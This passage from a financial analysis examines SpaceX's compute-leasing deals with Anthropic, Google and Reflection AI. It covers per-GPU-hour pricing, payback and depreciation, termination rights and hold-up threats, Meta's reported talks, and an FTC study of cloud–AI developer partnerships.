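Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged their deal. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) found two agreements in Anthropic's S-1 that together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The New York Times expected SpaceX to finish delivering that capacity in December, according to Faisal's *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026). Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but the parties can reduce or cancel the payments under certain conditions, according to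 IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

On 5 June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with a lower fee while SpaceX brought the chips into service. Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models, signed later in June. Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026) puts Reflection's rent at $150 million a month for Nvidia's GB300 systems at Colossus 2. Nvidia invested about $800 million in Reflection in 2025, so it may have funded part of the rent for its own chips.

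| Tenant | Monthly fee | Capacity | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as disclosed in May | $1.25 billion | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | To May 2029 | Bloomberg |
| Anthropic, as enlarged | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | Two agreements | Through 2029 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 GPUs | October 2026 to June 2029 | Dong |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | GB300 systems at Colossus 2 | July 2026 through 2029 | Constantin |

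The New York Times put Google's payments at roughly $800 million a month, somewhat below the figure in SpaceX's filing, possibly because Google may accept fewer chips than it ordered and pay proportionately less.

SpaceX had an obvious use for the money. Its AI business lost $2.469 billion in one quarter before the leases began, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX was also about to go public and hoped to raise $75 billion. Analysts told Roytburg that the lease gave SpaceX a well-known AI customer to show investors, who might then value it more like a cloud company. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon traded at roughly twice the multiple of expected earnings that Boeing and Lockheed Martin did. The basic rule leaves out the gain from a higher share price, which could justify accepting a lower rent.

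Alderson raises two further possibilities. Musk was in a legal battle with OpenAI, and helping Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI. Google was a large shareholder in SpaceX, so it stood to gain if its own contract raised the share price. Alderson thinks financial engineering played some part, but that the chip shortage was also real. Anthropic had its own reason to want the capacity, since it was rationing customers' usage at peak hours.

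The first Anthropic lease easily satisfies the rule, based on what SpaceX was earning at the time. The rent was $15 billion a year. Chkaiban's estimates put the cost of running Colossus 1 at no more than $1.5 billion a year, and doubling that to allow for the chips at Colossus 2 still leaves SpaceX $12 billion. Grok's entire revenue was below $1 billion, so at that size it could not have lost more than that to Anthropic. Refusing the lease would have made sense only if SpaceX believed the chips could make Grok far more valuable in the future.

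The answer is less clear for the later capacity. SpaceX had already rented out Colossus 1, so the additional chips presumably came from newer sites that were better suited to training Grok. SpaceX also has more to lose to Anthropic than it did in May, because it has bought Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Giving Anthropic more capacity could help it take customers from Cursor. However, Anthropic has contracts with many other providers for the following years. As those providers' sites open, a refusal by SpaceX to supply Anthropic would hold it back less.

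### The price of an hour on one chip

Leases of different sizes are easier to compare per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. A month has about 730 hours, so

price per GPU-hour = monthly fee ÷ (number of GPUs × 730)

Google's terms come to about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Anthropic's price is less certain because SpaceX has not disclosed how many chips the original $1.25 billion a month covered. robonomics assumed that Anthropic had all of Colossus 1 and inferred another 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000. With that many GPUs, Anthropic paid about $5.30 per GPU-hour. If the fee covered only the 220,000 GPUs usually attributed to Colossus 1, as Alderson assumed, the price would be about $7.80.

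Most of the gap between the two tenants probably comes from the type of chip. Alderson guesses that Google is renting GB200s, while most of Anthropic's chips were H100s and H200s. By Nvidia's specifications, one GPU in a GB200 system performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same speed. If Google's 110,000 GPUs are GB200s, they would equal 275,000 H100s. Anthropic's 325,000 would equal about 512,000 if those at Colossus 2 are all Blackwells.

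| Basis | Anthropic | Google | Google's price relative to Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per GPU-hour, with 325,000 GPUs for Anthropic | $5.30 | $11.50 | 2.2 times |
| Per GPU-hour, with 220,000 GPUs for Anthropic | $7.80 | $11.50 | 1.5 times |
| Per H100-equivalent hour, with 325,000 GPUs for Anthropic | $3.30 | $4.60 | 1.4 times |

Several other differences could explain the rest. Google's fee also pays for ordinary processors, memory and other components. A uniform set of new chips can both train large models and serve users, which makes it useful to more customers than the mixed chips at Colossus 1. Google also has some protection against late delivery, since it could have left or reduced its payments if SpaceX had not supplied the agreed number of GPUs by 30 September or during a one-month grace period. Anthropic may have received a discount for being the first and largest tenant,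 just before SpaceX sold its shares.

The price gap therefore doesn't show that SpaceX had more bargaining power over Google than over Anthropic. Anthropic had the more urgent shortage and, on these estimates, still paid less per unit of compute.

The number of chips in Reflection's contract has not been published, but its fee would rent about 18,000 GPUs at Google's price. That price is a more useful comparison than the price for the older chips at Colossus 1, because Reflection's chips are probably at least as new as Google's.

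### Claims about returns

The day after the announcement, Chkaiban estimated that the Anthropic lease would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, with more than $2.5 billion of cash profit. His revenue estimate equals roughly $1.60 to $2.10 per GPU-hour for the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. The actual annual rent was about four times his estimate, partly because the final lease also covered chips at Colossus 2. But even the lower estimate of what Anthropic paid per chip is more than twice his per-chip figure.

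Chkaiban was right that running costs would be small compared with the rent. Alderson estimates that electricity for 300 megawatts would cost about $160 million a year from the grid, or around $90 million in fuel for the site's own gas turbines. The grid figure is about 1 per cent of Anthropic's original $15 billion annual rent. Staff, repairs and replacement parts would add to the running costs. The cash margin is high because nearly all the cost of an AI data centre comes before it opens.

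A confidential March 2026 draft of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave construction costs of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, against an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. A later draft omitted the $2.7 million figure and said only that SpaceX had built the site for considerably less than the benchmark. Analysts at PitchBook combined the deleted figure with Anthropic's rent and concluded that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

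The $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly excludes the chips. SpaceX called it the cost of "data center construction", and the later draft treats computing hardware as a separate cost. The figure also looks too low to include chips. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a megawatt supports 500 chips, and $2.7 million comes to $5,400 per chip. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. The figure may exclude the gas turbines too, since SpaceX listed power infrastructure separately from construction.

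PitchBook's calculation is also weak because it used the cost of the first clusters at Colossus 2, while most of the chips in Anthropic's original lease were probably at Colossus 1.

robonomics cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK that SpaceX spent $29 billion per gigawatt, or $29 million per megawatt. That is more than ten times the construction figure. robonomics puts the power needed for Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs at about 590 megawatts, which would make the investment about $17 billion. At $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX would need nearly 14 months of rent to recover it, not counting running costs. Alderson divided a total building cost of about $40 billion by the combined rent from Anthropic and Google and got a similar result, around 18 months. His total includes capacity that SpaceX had not leased out, so SpaceX may recover the cost of the leased part sooner.

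Musk has claimed a return of $50 billion a year on $35 billion invested. If "return" means revenue, that figure matches the contracts. The monthly fees of $3.1 billion from Anthropic, $920 million from Google and $150 million from Reflection add up to $4.17 billion, or about $50 billion a year. SpaceX will earn that much only once it has delivered all the contracted capacity, and only while all three tenants stay.

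Musk's $35 billion figure is harder to check. Anthropic's original lease brought in about $25 billion per gigawatt a year on robonomics' assumptions. Google's would bring in about $55 billion per gigawatt if its chips need the same power each. At those rates, rent of $50 billion a year would take between 0.9 and 2 gigawatts, requiring an investment of $26 billion to $58 billion at ARK's cost per gigawatt. Musk's figure is in the lower part of that range. His claim is plausible as a ratio of revenue to investment, but would be a large exaggeration if it referred to profit.

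### Depreciation and empty buildings

Payback figures don't account for the chips wearing out or becoming obsolete. Accountants account for this with depreciation, which spreads the price of an asset over its useful life. By ARK's cost figure, the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 would have required $8.7 billion, or about $1.7 billion a year in depreciation over five years. That would have equaled most of the $2.5 billion in cash profit that Chkaiban first expected. At the rent Anthropic actually agreed to, depreciation is a much smaller share of cash profit.

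Depreciation was already a large expense for SpaceX before the leases. Its AI business made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, but only $1.2 billion excluding depreciation and some other charges. The chips at Colossus 1 would have lost value whether or not SpaceX rented them out, so their depreciation was no reason to refuse Anthropic. Buying more chips would add to depreciation, so SpaceX has reason to consider how long the rent will last before it does so.

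SpaceX's AI business spent $16.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its revenue of $7.56 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). At that rate, it would spend Musk's $35 billion in a little over six months.

The table below roughly estimates how much the profit from one new gigawatt of capacity depends on keeping it full. It assumes that the gigawatt costs $29 billion with chips, earns $25 billion a year when full and costs $3 billion a year to run while occupied. It leaves out interest, taxes and any value the chips have after three years.

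| What happens over three years | Rent | Running cost | Result after the $29 billion investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant stays at full rent | $75 billion | $9 billion | $37 billion gain |
| Rent halves after one year | $50 billion | $9 billion | $12 billion gain |
| The site is empty after one year | $25 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion loss |
| The site is empty after six months | $12.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $18 billion loss |

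A provider can survive a sharp fall in rents, but not a long period without tenants. Either side can end SpaceX's leases at short notice, so their full value is far from guaranteed. In May the investor Gene Munster gave the Anthropic deal an 80 per cent chance of lasting another two years.

If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another customer for a very large number of chips. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that the building programme needs customers from outside the technology sector. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google Cloud's AI business, told Roytburg that governments and large companies choose data centres largely by location and want backups in case one fails. A few sites around Memphis don't meet those needs well. The most likely replacements are other AI developers, but a fall in demand for AI would probably affect them at the same time as Anthropic. SpaceX could therefore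 easily lose Anthropic at a time when it is hard to rent the chips to anyone else.

Leasing out capacity has been good for SpaceX's finances so far. In the third quarter, the company made its first operating profit as a public company, and its AI revenue overtook revenue from Starlink, its satellite internet service (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Gerut attributes the growth in AI revenue to Cursor and Grok as well as the leases.

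### The cost to SpaceX's own models

When outsiders are willing to pay $11.50 an hour for a chip, using it internally means giving up that rent. A Grok project that occupies 10,000 such chips for a year costs SpaceX about $1 billion in lost rent. Musk appears to have adopted this reasoning. In November 2026 he told staff that the most important measure was how much money each chip earned, rather than the model's benchmark scores, according to the New York Times report that Faisal relays. He also warned that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

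By then, renting capacity to Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Musk warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence, according to Udinmwen's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (2026). He also reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can’t compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

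SpaceX cut its own AI work in the same month. It laid off about 60 people, most of the team that had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Video generation needs a lot of compute, which makes it an obvious target for cuts when a company starts to judge chips by the revenue they bring in.

The leases did not start Grok's difficulties. Eight of xAI's co-founders and much of its training team had left by the time the Google deal was public, and Grok had never filled the capacity that xAI built for it. But the rental business makes a recovery harder. It gives managers a reason to move chips away from a weak model, which then has less chance to improve and so earns even less per chip.

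Musk's measure could also mislead SpaceX about which projects are worth keeping. Rent arrives every month, but a training run earns nothing until the model is finished, and most of the experiments behind a good model fail. A company that ranks uses of its chips by current income will tend to rent out too many of them. The rule at the start of this section avoids this mistake only if the profit from a company's own use includes the value of future models, which nobody can estimate well. SpaceX has kept some room to take the capacity back. In May Musk called the Anthropic lease short-term and said the company might need the compute again.

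A provider whose own models sell poorly gives up little by renting chips to a rival, and it has few customers for the rival to take. This helps explain what Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls a paradox, that SpaceX earns so much by supporting the companies it wants to beat. A provider with a popular model would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

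### Meta's reported talks

Meta, which has a different business, may face the same choice. In July 2026 the New York Times reported that Anthropic was in early talks to lease capacity from Meta for about $10 billion over two years. Anthropic had raised the idea in June and wanted the right to cancel early, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). The rent would be about $416 million a month, a third of what Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. That would rent about 50,000 GPUs at the price Google pays SpaceX, or nearly 110,000 at the lower price Anthropic pays.

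Meta has a similar reason to want the money. In the week of the report, it committed more than $50 billion to a data-centre campus in Louisiana, and rental income would recover some of its spending. A customer as prominent as Anthropic could also help Meta enter a rental market where the large cloud companies, SpaceX and many start-ups already compete.

Meta would probably give up more profit than SpaceX did at Colossus 1, because it can use spare GPUs to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks, which already make money. But Meta earns most of its profit from advertising, and a stronger Claude would take little of that directly. It would mainly threaten Meta's newer business of selling access to models. A week before the report, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, a model designed for programming, which is one of Claude's main uses.

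Some of Meta's servers use Nvidia GPUs and others use its own MTIA chips. Adapting Anthropic's software to MTIA would take considerable work, so SiliconANGLE expects Anthropic to prefer the GPUs. Meta could rent the GPUs to other customers more easily than its MTIA chips, so it would have less reason to offer Anthropic a discount on them. Meta would also charge more rent for a right to cancel early.

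## Termination rights and the threat to raise the price

Anthropic's commitments to Google and SpaceX are almost the same size on paper, but the $121.3 billion for Google is a take-or-pay minimum and the $120.5 billion for SpaceX is a ceiling. SpaceX and Anthropic each have the right to terminate their agreements early, and either could end them by the middle of 2027.

A take-or-pay contract protects the provider against a fall in demand and, if the provider can't leave either, protects the developer against a rise in prices. A contract that both sides can leave protects neither for longer than the notice period. Ninety days' notice is short for a developer that normally arranges compute 12 to 18 months ahead. It may be enough for a provider with other customers waiting, but not for one that has to fill an empty data centre in a weak market.

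Some contracts also have a delivery guarantee that lets the developer leave or pay less if the provider is late. This helps less in a shortage, because the developer then has to look for replacement chips when everyone else is short of them too.

### The value of a right to leave

A termination right is a kind of option, because its holder can use it but doesn't have to. A developer would use it if similar chips became cheaper elsewhere, and a provider would use it if another customer would pay more. The other side will often agree to a new price to keep the contract, so the right can be valuable even if it is never used.

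Suppose a developer rents a block of chips for two years at 1.0 a year, and the market price in the second year is equally likely to be 1.4 or 0.6. If changing partners costs nothing, the second year's price depends on who may leave:

| Who may leave after one year | Price if the market rises to 1.4 | Price if the market falls to 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
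| Only the developer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Only the provider | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Either side | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A termination right is worth 0.2 to the side that holds it. When both sides have one, the average price is the same as in a fixed contract, but the actual price follows the market. The rights are worth more when the market price is more uncertain. If the possible prices were 1.8 and 0.2, each right would be worth 0.4.

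Changing partners does cost something, and the side that can do it more cheaply has the advantage. Suppose moving would cost the developer 0.3 and finding a new tenant would cost the provider 0.1. At a market price of 1.4, the developer would pay up to 1.7 to stay, and the provider would accept as little as 1.3 to keep it. If they split the difference, the price is 1.5. In general,

new price = market price + (developer's cost of moving − provider's cost of finding a new tenant) ÷ 2

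The extra 0.1 is a mild form of hold-up. The formula assumes that the developer can find chips somewhere at the market price. If it can't, it would pay up to whatever it would lose by doing without them, which could be far more.

### What SpaceX and Anthropic agreed

SpaceX and Anthropic signed their first agreements on 3 May 2026. In a passage of its S-1 dated 20 May and quoted by Willison, SpaceX disclosed monthly payments through May 2029 and said either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. On 28 May, Musk objected to descriptions of a three-year deal, writing that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". He called the deal "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center*.

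Malik (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* that SpaceX then amended its prospectus on 1 June to add that the 90-day right applied only after an initial three months. This mostly reconciles the accounts. Payments end in May 2029 if nobody gives notice, and the shortest the lease could last is about 180 days, which is the initial three months plus the 90 days. Musk's wording puts the notice after the 180 days, which would make the minimum about 270. The prospectus is the better guide because SpaceX is legally liable for errors in it.

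By October the two companies had changed the terms. Anthropic's S-1 describes two agreements that neither side can cancel during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one and in March for the other. The notice period is still 90 days. The table below follows Cape Fear Advisors in assuming that a party can give notice only after the initial period ends. Anthropic gives only the month in which each period ends, so the last column shows a range for its two agreements.

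| Account of the terms | First possible notice | Earliest end of the lease |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's S-1, 20 May 2026 | On signing, 3 May 2026 | About 1 August 2026 |
| Musk's post of 28 May, taken literally | About 30 October 2026 | Late January 2027 |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, 1 June | Early August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October, first agreement | January 2027 | 1 April to 1 May 2027 |
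| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October, second agreement | March 2027 | 30 May to 29 June 2027 |
| Google's agreement, 5 June | 1 January 2027 | About 1 April 2027 |

The agreement's ceiling rose along with the minimum period. It was $84.5 billion in a draft of Anthropic's filing that Reuters saw in September, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). A month later it was $120.5 billion.

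Most of the $120.5 billion depends on both companies choosing to continue, even if the payments before December are counted as certain. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* put the value of the original six months at no more than $7.5 billion. Under the October terms, Anthropic would pay between about $12 billion and $22 billion in rent from December until the earliest exits, depending on how the $3.1 billion a month divides between the two agreements and on the day each initial period ends.

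Musk said the short term was SpaceX's own request. The exit clause helped SpaceX when staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked on 29 May whether the company had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. Companies must file an ordinary business contract if they depend on it substantially. SpaceX replied that either side could leave without penalty and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or to its own models. It did not file the agreements, so the public has only the two companies' summaries of them.

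### Late delivery and the Google contract

The delivery guarantee in Google's contract with SpaceX let Google leave or pay less if SpaceX had not supplied all the chips by the end of October. From January 2027, either side can also end the contract for any reason with 90 days' notice.

In June, Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) that Google could owe at most about $5.5 billion of the contract's $30.4 billion before it was free to leave. If SpaceX delivered nothing, Google would owe nothing. In a later article in the same series, Cape Fear Advisors argued that SpaceX had not yet built the capacity when it signed. If the chips had already been running, SpaceX would have given up about $2.76 billion in rent by waiting until October to charge the full fee.

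The guarantee therefore put the construction risk on SpaceX, which had to spend several billion dollars before Google owed it the full fee. SpaceX may not have delivered everything. If Google is paying less than the full fee because it took fewer chips, the figure Faisal relays would correspond to about 96,000 GPUs.

### Palihapitiya's argument

In an episode of the *All-In* podcast published on 8 November 2026, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that if data-centre capacity became scarce, SpaceX could use its termination right to cancel Anthropic's agreements and offer new ones at two to three times the price. He said Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He called this "the kingmaking move", according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

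He expected politics to cause the scarcity. Democrats had just won several governorships, and the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a pause on approving new data centres. He thought the new governors might end tax breaks for data centres and slow construction, which would let companies that already had capacity charge more for it.

A pause on approvals would come too late to have much direct effect on supply in the spring of 2027, when SpaceX could first end the Anthropic agreements. Governors elected in November take office in 2027, and most sites due to open by that summer will already have their permits. Prices could still rise early if developers expected a shortage in 2028 and hurried to sign contracts. Financing is a more immediate threat to supply, since some of Anthropic's other providers have not yet raised the money for the capacity they have promised.

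SpaceX's own expansion plans, however, would tend to lower prices. It had about 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September, and Musk hoped to add around 10 more in 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租算力* (2026). A political slowdown could prevent some of that expansion, and Deutsche Bank analysts warned of delays to SpaceX's projects in Texas. SpaceX would then earn more on its existing chips but have fewer new ones to rent out.

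SpaceX's revenue forecast isn't based on prices doubling either. IT之家 reports that SpaceX expects $300 billion to $500 billion from 10 gigawatts, which is $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt if the figures are annual. That range lies between the estimates of $25 billion for Anthropic's original lease and $55 billion for Google's, so the forecast is consistent with newer chips at roughly today's prices or slightly lower.

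### Replacing the chips

Anthropic could not replace all of SpaceX's capacity within the 90-day notice period. At the rents per gigawatt above, $3.1 billion a month pays for roughly 1 to 1.5 gigawatts, and no provider is known to have that much idle. But Anthropic has known since October at the latest that SpaceX could leave in the spring, which gives it at least five months to prepare for the first exit and seven for the second. The two agreements also end about two months apart, so SpaceX could not take back all the chips at once.

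Anthropic also wouldn't need to replace all the lost compute to keep Claude running, since research takes most of its compute. If SpaceX was the source of its expensive short-term compute, as the matching $5.0 billion figures suggest, the other half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending went to other providers. Their compute would probably have been enough to serve customers if Anthropic had stopped most of its research, although software tuned to Nvidia GPUs can't move to Google's or Amazon's chips without changes.

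By spring, Anthropic will be more vulnerable to losing SpaceX. SpaceX's full rent is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly twice what Anthropic spent with all its other providers in the third quarter. Unless the other providers deliver much more by then, losing SpaceX would leave Anthropic with about a third of its compute, measured by cost, and almost none to spare for research. Anthropic could probably keep most of its customers, but its next models would be late, which is a serious loss when rivals release new ones every few months.

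### Other customers for the chips

SpaceX's threat is credible only if it has a better use for the chips than renting them out at the current price. Some evidence suggests that it does. SpaceX signed Google and Reflection AI within two months of signing Anthropic, and Musk said in November that Google wanted more compute (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). SpaceX also told the SEC that it could easily find other customers, though it had a legal reason to say so.

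Replacing Anthropic would take more than three contracts the size of Google's. SpaceX could use some of the chips for Grok, but Grok has not had enough users to fill the capacity SpaceX already had. For Palihapitiya's purposes, the replacement tenants would also have to be willing to pay far more than Anthropic does now. If they would pay only the same rent, Anthropic could offer slightly more and expect SpaceX to accept.

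Whether SpaceX should threaten to raise the price depends heavily on how long the chips would stand empty if Anthropic left. Suppose SpaceX demands double the rent for a year. If Anthropic accepts, SpaceX gains $37 billion. If Anthropic refuses and SpaceX takes three months to find new tenants at the old price, SpaceX loses about $9 billion. The demand is then worth making if the chance that Anthropic accepts is above 20 per cent, or above 50 per cent if the chips would stand empty for the whole year.

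These figures don't account for the risk that Anthropic makes a counter-offer, which SpaceX would find hard to turn down with a gigawatt about to fall idle. They do show that Palihapitiya's idea isn't absurd in a tight market, where a provider that can find new tenants quickly risks fairly little by asking for a higher price.

### Whether Anthropic could pay

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, its latest full quarter, was $16.956 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. Doubling the monthly rent of $3.1 billion would raise it to $6.2 billion, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue, and tripling it would raise it to $9.3 billion.

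Anthropic's revenue will probably be higher by the spring. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that it would total $81.7 billion over the four quarters after September if growth slowed, or $193.6 billion if growth continued at the third quarter's pace.

| Monthly rent to SpaceX | Share of third-quarter revenue | Share of revenue in the following year, slow growth | Share of revenue in the following year, fast growth |
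|---|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, as agreed | 55% | 46% | 19% |
| $6.2 billion, doubled | 110% | 91% | 38% |
| $9.3 billion, tripled | 165% | 137% | 58% |

Anthropic could pay a doubled price out of revenue only if it kept growing very fast. If it grew more slowly, it would have to draw on investors' money, which it could do for a few months. But it would still owe other providers their minimum payments, and its total compute bill was already 58% of revenue in the third quarter.

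The argument is easier to believe for the chips that serve customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Serving customers took less than a third of its $8.9 billion of compute spending, so each dollar spent on that compute brought in more than $5. Anthropic could pay two or three times as much for those chips and still cover their cost. It would be much less willing to pay that for research chips, because delaying an experiment doesn't immediately lose it customers. If SpaceX asked too much for all the capacity, Anthropic could keep the chips it needs for customers and give up the rest.

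Palihapitiya's multiples also look more realistic when applied to the rent first disclosed in May, $1.25 billion a month. Doubling that would give $2.5 billion, which is less than Anthropic has since agreed to pay, though it now gets more chips.

### The effect on other customers

Google and Reflection AI have similar exit clauses, so they would learn from how SpaceX treated Anthropic. Google could give notice as early as January. New customers would ask for a longer period without cancellation, or a lower price to compensate for the risk. A sudden tripling of the rent would also be hard to reconcile with Musk's public promise in May that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic "hanging" and would give it "a reasonable off-ramp".

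SpaceX has a lot of future business to protect. Doubling Anthropic's rent would bring in an extra $37 billion a year. If SpaceX reached even the $300 billion at the lower end of its forecast for 10 gigawatts, giving wary customers a discount of about 12 per cent would cost it as much. In a severe shortage, however, customers might have to accept whatever terms SpaceX offered, and the damage to its reputation would only show later. Raising the rent to the market price would also do less damage than raising it far above that, since every customer signed a contract that SpaceX can end.

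A more modest increase might bring Anthropic's price up to Google's. On rough estimates for the original leases, Google pays about 1.4 times as much as Anthropic for the same amount of compute. If that gap reflects what SpaceX could get from other customers, and also applies to the capacity Anthropic has added since, Anthropic's rent might rise from $3.1 billion to about $4.3 billion a month. For SpaceX to charge two to three times the current price, there would have to be a much worse shortage, in which Anthropic could not find compute elsewhere and SpaceX had several large customers waiting.

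SpaceX could have tried this from August, when the June terms allowed it to give notice and Anthropic was paying heavily for short-term compute. Instead, the two companies agreed on larger contracts and new no-cancellation periods. Neither has disclosed how many chips the $3.1 billion covers, so SpaceX may have raised the price per chip in those talks. But it also gave up its right to terminate until 2027, which a company planning to exploit a shortage would be reluctant to do.

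### Musk's reply and Anthropic's own exit

Musk answered Palihapitiya on X the same day. He agreed that the clause worked both ways, and said that SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. He wrote that neither side should complain about how the gamble turned out. He had made a similar point in June, writing that the deal might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price. He has claimed a separate right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI causes harm.

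He is right that the clause is symmetrical, but which company would find it easier to use depends on the supply of computing capacity. In a shortage, Anthropic would find it very hard to move, while SpaceX could easily find another tenant. In a glut, Anthropic could choose among providers, while SpaceX would have to look for someone to fill a gigawatt or more.

Cape Fear Advisors expect SpaceX's capacity to be the first that Anthropic gives up. Anthropic already plans to replace its short-term compute, and the SpaceX agreements are the only ones it names that either party can end on 90 days' notice. Take-or-pay contracts with other suppliers also support this forecast, because using chips that Anthropic must pay for anyway adds little to its costs, while keeping SpaceX's chips costs another $3.1 billion a month. A company with more compute than it needs would therefore drop SpaceX first,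 even if SpaceX charged slightly less per chip than the others.

Some replacement capacity is due in 2027. AMD and Anthropic plan to have their first gigawatt ready in the first half of the year, and the data-centre company TeraWulf is due to begin supplying about 401 megawatts late in the year. But Anthropic can give SpaceX notice from January, and it expects to pay nearly all of its $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments after September. If it left at the first opportunity, in April, it could be short of compute for months. It is more likely to leave in late 2027, unless demand for Claude weakens.

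Reports in November suggested that Anthropic might stop renting after the middle of 2027. According to 凤凰网科技, Musk replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back, but that he thought the opposite might happen. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's pace, he may be right, because it could need SpaceX's chips as well as the new ones arriving elsewhere. Even then, each new gigawatt from other suppliers makes Anthropic's threat to leave more credible, which could help it ask SpaceX for a lower price.

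## Investment, exclusivity and information as the price of capacity

A provider can gain from a deal in ways other than rent. It might charge a developer less, or invest in it, in return for shares, a promise to buy from no other provider, or a right to use the developer's models. In the earlier bargaining example, the two sides settled on a rent of 1.3. The provider would do equally well with a rent of 1.0 and shares it expects to be worth 0.3. A young developer with little cash may prefer this arrangement, and so may a provider that expects the shares to rise.

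| Form of payment | What the provider gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | A share of the developer's future value, sometimes with votes or a board seat | Control, unless it holds most of the votes |
| Exclusive supply | All of the developer's spending on capacity | Any assurance that the developer will keep growing |
| First refusal on new capacity | A chance to match a rival provider's offer before the developer accepts it | Power to stop the developer going elsewhere once it declines to match |
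| Resale rights | Income from selling the developer's models to its own cloud customers | A say in which models the developer builds |
| Revenue share | A percentage of the developer's sales, even in years when the developer makes a loss | Votes, or any protection if sales fall |
| Confidential information | Knowledge of the developer's plans, finances or methods | Freedom to use it in any way the contract forbids |

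A right of first refusal discourages some rival providers from bidding, which leaves the developer with fewer offers to bargain with. A rival may spend months preparing an offer, and it wins the contract only if the existing provider, which knows the developer's needs better, decides that the terms aren't worth matching.

Equity can make it worthwhile to supply a competitor. In the earlier example of a lease that let a tenant sell $10 billion more a year, the provider lost $200 million of profit on its own models. If the tenant keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it earns $2 billion more, and a provider that owns 10 per cent of the tenant gets its $200 million back. In general,

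break-even stake = provider's lost profit ÷ tenant's extra profit

With a larger stake, the provider gains from its rival's growth even before it counts the rent.

A stake also makes hold-up less profitable, because any extra rent the provider charges lowers the value of its own shares in the developer. A provider that owns 27 per cent of a developer and raises the developer's rent by $1 billion loses about $270 million in share value. It still gains about $730 million, so the stake reduces the incentive for hold-up but does not remove it.

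### The Federal Trade Commission's study

Providers and developers rarely publish their agreements. The fullest account of them is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The FTC can order companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply their agreements, their reasons for making them and any analysis of the effect on competition. The companies sent material until September.

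By the time of publication, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the providers received equity and shares of revenue. At least one agreement let the provider's executives consult with the developer's, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. At least one required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as current and capable as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model first through its own service or keep a better version there to attract customers.

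The developers got cheaper compute, which fits the idea that providers took part of their gain in other forms. Some of the discounts were much larger than those providers advertise, and Google already advertised about 56 per cent off certain GPUs for a three-year commitment. The staff did not collect the discounts that other large customers negotiate privately, so the developers may have paid what is normal for buyers of their size.

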